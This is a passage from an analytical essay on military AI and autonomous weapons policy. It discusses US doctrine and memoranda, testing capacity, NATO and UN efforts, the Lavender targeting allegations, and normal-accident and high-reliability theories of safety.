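President Trump's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) tells agencies to adopt AI faster and remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". It also requires AI systems to be reliable and controllable, and defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. It calls for standard testing methods within 120 days and, if money is available, a test range. It leaves officials to decide what to do when faster adoption conflicts with these assurance requirements.

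According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, which carries a Bloomberg report, the Joint Staff approved a revision of American targeting doctrine in April 2026 but did not publish it. The revision anticipates "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", which would move people from in the loop to on the loop. It adds that the speed of future warfare and adversaries' progress "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. The official was describing current practice, so the reply does not contradict the revision's account of a possible future. But the revision's argument worries Perrow's followers, because each side's fear of the other's speed becomes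 a reason to give up its own buffers.

Most of the other recent changes concern how fast weapons reach the troops. In May 2025 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, ordered the Pentagon's independent office for operational testing cut to 46 people, about half its previous size. Directive 3000.09 relies on that office to set standards for realistic tests and to decide which software changes need new tests. A smaller office might work more efficiently, but it has fewer people to look for hidden interactions just as the number of autonomous weapons rises.

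In September 2026 Hegseth signed a memorandum on weapons that shoot down or disable drones. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* lists its main rules:

- Commanders must weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the weapon.
- Anyone who refuses a request must sign an explanation and send it to the task force that coordinates counter-drone work.
- A service may not repeat a safety review of the same system for the same use unless a material change creates a new risk.
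- Legal reviews should take no more than ten days once reviewers have the information they need.

*Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, the department's release in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer, adds that the memorandum doesn't change the rules for using these weapons or permit compromises on safety. So it speeds up approval without changing how the decision to fire is made. Delay is also dangerous, because people may die if a cautious official holds up a good defence against drones for months.

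The rule against repeated reviews depends on someone judging whether a change is material, and that judgment can be wrong. Knight Capital's reused flag and CrowdStrike's new settings both looked like minor changes, but each activated a fault that earlier checks had missed. If several services rely on one review, a fault it missed can affect all of them.

The department has also changed what it expects of its suppliers. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that in early 2026 the department began to require AI companies to accept "any lawful use" of their models. The department then took coercive action against Anthropic, which had refused to remove safeguards against use in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. Trump's order adds that no company may be able to disable a system that troops depend on. That is sensible during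 a battle, when a remote off switch could fail or fall into enemy hands. But a supplier may know best where its model is unreliable, and a contract can provide a check by ruling out those uses well before any fighting begins.

### NATO and the United Nations

NATO's members adopted similar principles in their 2021 AI strategy. Their principle of "governability" calls for the ability to detect unintended consequences and to disengage or deactivate a system that does not behave as intended. Its wording is almost the same as that of the American principle incorporated in Directive 3000.09. Common principles may help allies who share an airspace, but they do not specify how long a weapon may search or who must approve a shot. Each country also still tests its own equipment and trains its own crews.

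The main international talks on autonomous weapons take place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty on weapons that cause excessive or indiscriminate harm. The states decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a text. In 2023 they agreed to work on elements of a possible agreement without settling whether it would be binding. The Congressional Research Service noted in March 2026 that international forums still had no agreed definition of a lethal autonomous weapon.

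Since 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross has called for legal limits on where autonomous weapons operate, for how long and on what scale, a proposal that would bear directly on coupling. A limit on scale would restrict how many wrong attacks one fault could cause, which the American directive does not do. However, such limits would not create a pause between opposing forces, and they would be as hard to verify as an agreed pause.

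### Seconds for each target

Much of the argument about AI in recent wars concerns how long a person looks at each target before approving an attack, but there is little firm evidence about this. The Pentagon's assurance that people make every targeting decision does not cover how long they take. The department announced an investigation into a strike that killed an estimated 120 children at an elementary school in Minab, Iran, beside a Revolutionary Guard naval base. NDTV mentions the inquiry in its report on AI doctrine but does not attribute the strike to AI, so it would be premature to blame the strike on a hurried review of a machine's suggestion.

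The most quoted figure, about 20 seconds of review per target, is an allegation. It comes from an April 2024 report in *+972 Magazine* by the journalist Yuval Abraham on Lavender, a program that Israeli intelligence officers said had marked tens of thousands of men in Gaza as suspected militants. One officer said he had spent about that long on each target before approving a bombing, mainly to check that the target was male. Abraham's sources also said the army knew the program was wrong in about 10 percent of cases. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants and said its systems were only tools for analysts, who had to examine each target independently.

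If the allegation is accurate, more time could have exposed some of the errors. The reported mistakes included men who shared a name with a militant or used a phone that had once belonged to one. Checking that a target is male cannot reveal either mistake, but an analyst with half an hour and a second source of intelligence might catch both. The pace was also largely a choice, because a man asleep at home, unlike a missile in flight, usually leaves time for a longer review. At 20 seconds each, one officer can review 100 targets in about 33 minutes. At 20 minutes each, the review would take one officer about 33 hours, or a team of four a little over eight hours.

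The other reading is that more time alone would have changed little. An analyst who spends 20 minutes on the same phone records that misled the program may only become more confident in the program's answer. Hawley's account of automation bias among Patriot crews is consistent with this reading. On this view, the reviewers needed extra time less than they needed independent information and commanders who wanted to hear about mistakes.

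Both readings seem partly right, because a reviewer needs both a second source and the time to consult it. The alleged error rate also reveals a problem with treating approval as a buffer. A person who approves each attack can stop a run of mistakes only after learning that the earlier attacks were mistaken. If nobody tells the reviewer who died in the last strike, the next approval is no better informed, and the errors continue even with a human in the loop.

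### How far armed forces meet the five conditions

American forces come closest to meeting the condition of realistic practice. The directive requires it, and so do the leaders of Project Agincourt, which Hegseth set up in September 2026 to prepare a new Autonomous Warfare Command. According to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*, they plan to use competitions, exercises and combat performance to decide which systems the forces buy in quantity, and they promise not to declare anything "ready on paper". This would address a common complaint that users see military software too late to change it.

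Such trials are much better at showing whether a weapon hits its targets than at revealing rare mistakes. A drone that attacks the wrong object once in 1,000 engagements has about a 90 percent chance of getting through 100 trial engagements without doing so. Units may then use thousands of these drones, and they will discover the fault in combat and suffer its consequences.

They are furthest from meeting the condition of long experience with a stable technology. Carrier crews could know their equipment thoroughly because it changed slowly. Agincourt's leaders want a system "built to adapt at scale", and the Army aims to speed up the fielding of autonomous combat vehicles, supply boats and other equipment by fiscal year 2028, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. Rapid change may be unavoidable when enemies adapt within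 weeks, but it means that crews will often face a machine that behaves differently from the one they practised with.

Error reporting is hard to assess from outside. Armed forces have good reasons to hide a weapon's faults from an enemy, and high-reliability habits depend on reports circulating among crews and engineers more than in public. But secrecy also keeps lessons from allies, other services and suppliers. UNU's commentary on speed in warfare proposes auditable records for autonomous systems, like those from an aircraft's black box, which would at least preserve the evidence.

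The directive requires clear procedures for switching a weapon off, but it does not assure junior operators that they won't be punished for a mistaken halt, an assurance that sailors on aircraft carriers have.

*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) describes how organizations drift towards accidents while following their own procedures. Before the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, schedule pressure had gradually reversed the burden of proof at NASA, until engineers who wanted to delay a launch had to show that it was unsafe. The paper is about AI companies, but the counter-drone memorandum creates a similar burden by requiring a signed explanation for every refusal. The paper also recommends putting safety objections in writing, so that managers cannot ignore them, but it wants them sent to someone independent of the people under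 pressure to deliver. The memorandum sends the explanations to the task force that coordinates counter-drone work.

### Can reliability spread?

The economist Avi Goldfarb and the political scientist Jon Lindsay argue that military AI works best in stable institutional settings, where data is good and people agree on what they want. Lindsay develops the point in *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*, arguing that commercial AI succeeds because companies have plentiful data, many chances to train their systems and laws that make business predictable. War is rare and confusing, and no authority enforces its rules. He therefore expects armed forces to use AI mostly in their more orderly activities, and to build more procedures around it.

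This favours the organizational view, because a machine's reliability then depends on the people and routines around it. An air base with fixed flight corridors, working radios and a well-drilled crew is a better place for an automatic defence than a crowded battlefield where allies have just arrived. But Lindsay also warns that the extra procedures could produce "unmanageable administrative complexity". This resembles Perrow's objection to added safety devices, and the Patriot standby rule of 2003 shows how a new procedure can interact badly with an old setting.

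Lindsay also revives an argument about the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's 1980s plan to shoot down nuclear missiles automatically. The computer scientist David Parnas resigned from one of its advisory panels because he thought nobody could make the software trustworthy. Its designers could not know what enemy missiles and decoys would look like in an attack, or test the system realistically before it was needed. Parnas wrote that military software usually becomes reliable through repairs in the field, and that programmers had flown to Navy ships by helicopter to make them. A nuclear attack would last 30 to 90 minutes, too short for such a visit, so the system would lose this improvised buffer. Engineers can now send a correction by radio, but they still have to work out what went wrong.

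Scharre doubts that many services and countries could all match the safety standard of American submarines. SUBSAFE, the submar
safety program, covers one kind of vessel in one navy and has a narrow aim, whereas autonomous weapons will belong to armies, navies and air forces with very different budgets and habits. Agincourt's leaders want each regional command to choose its own mix, which would give inspectors more kinds of machine to understand. Even a careful force would remain exposed to its opponent's mistakes in a confrontation.

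A high-reliability theorist could answer that SUBSAFE also began with a single navy, and that a central organization could do for autonomous weapons what SUBSAFE did for submarines. A Senate committee's bill would create a command for robotic and autonomous systems with its own career fields and authority over operational tests. Dedicated careers would help with Hawley's complaint that Patriot operators move on before they become proficient, and testers who worked beside the crews might learn of faults sooner. But the command Hegseth wants is meant to get autonomous weapons into service quickly. If it also judged whether they were ready, its inspectors would need the independence to refuse approval. When the proposal was two months old, Vincent (2026) reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that officials were already working to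 new deadlines.
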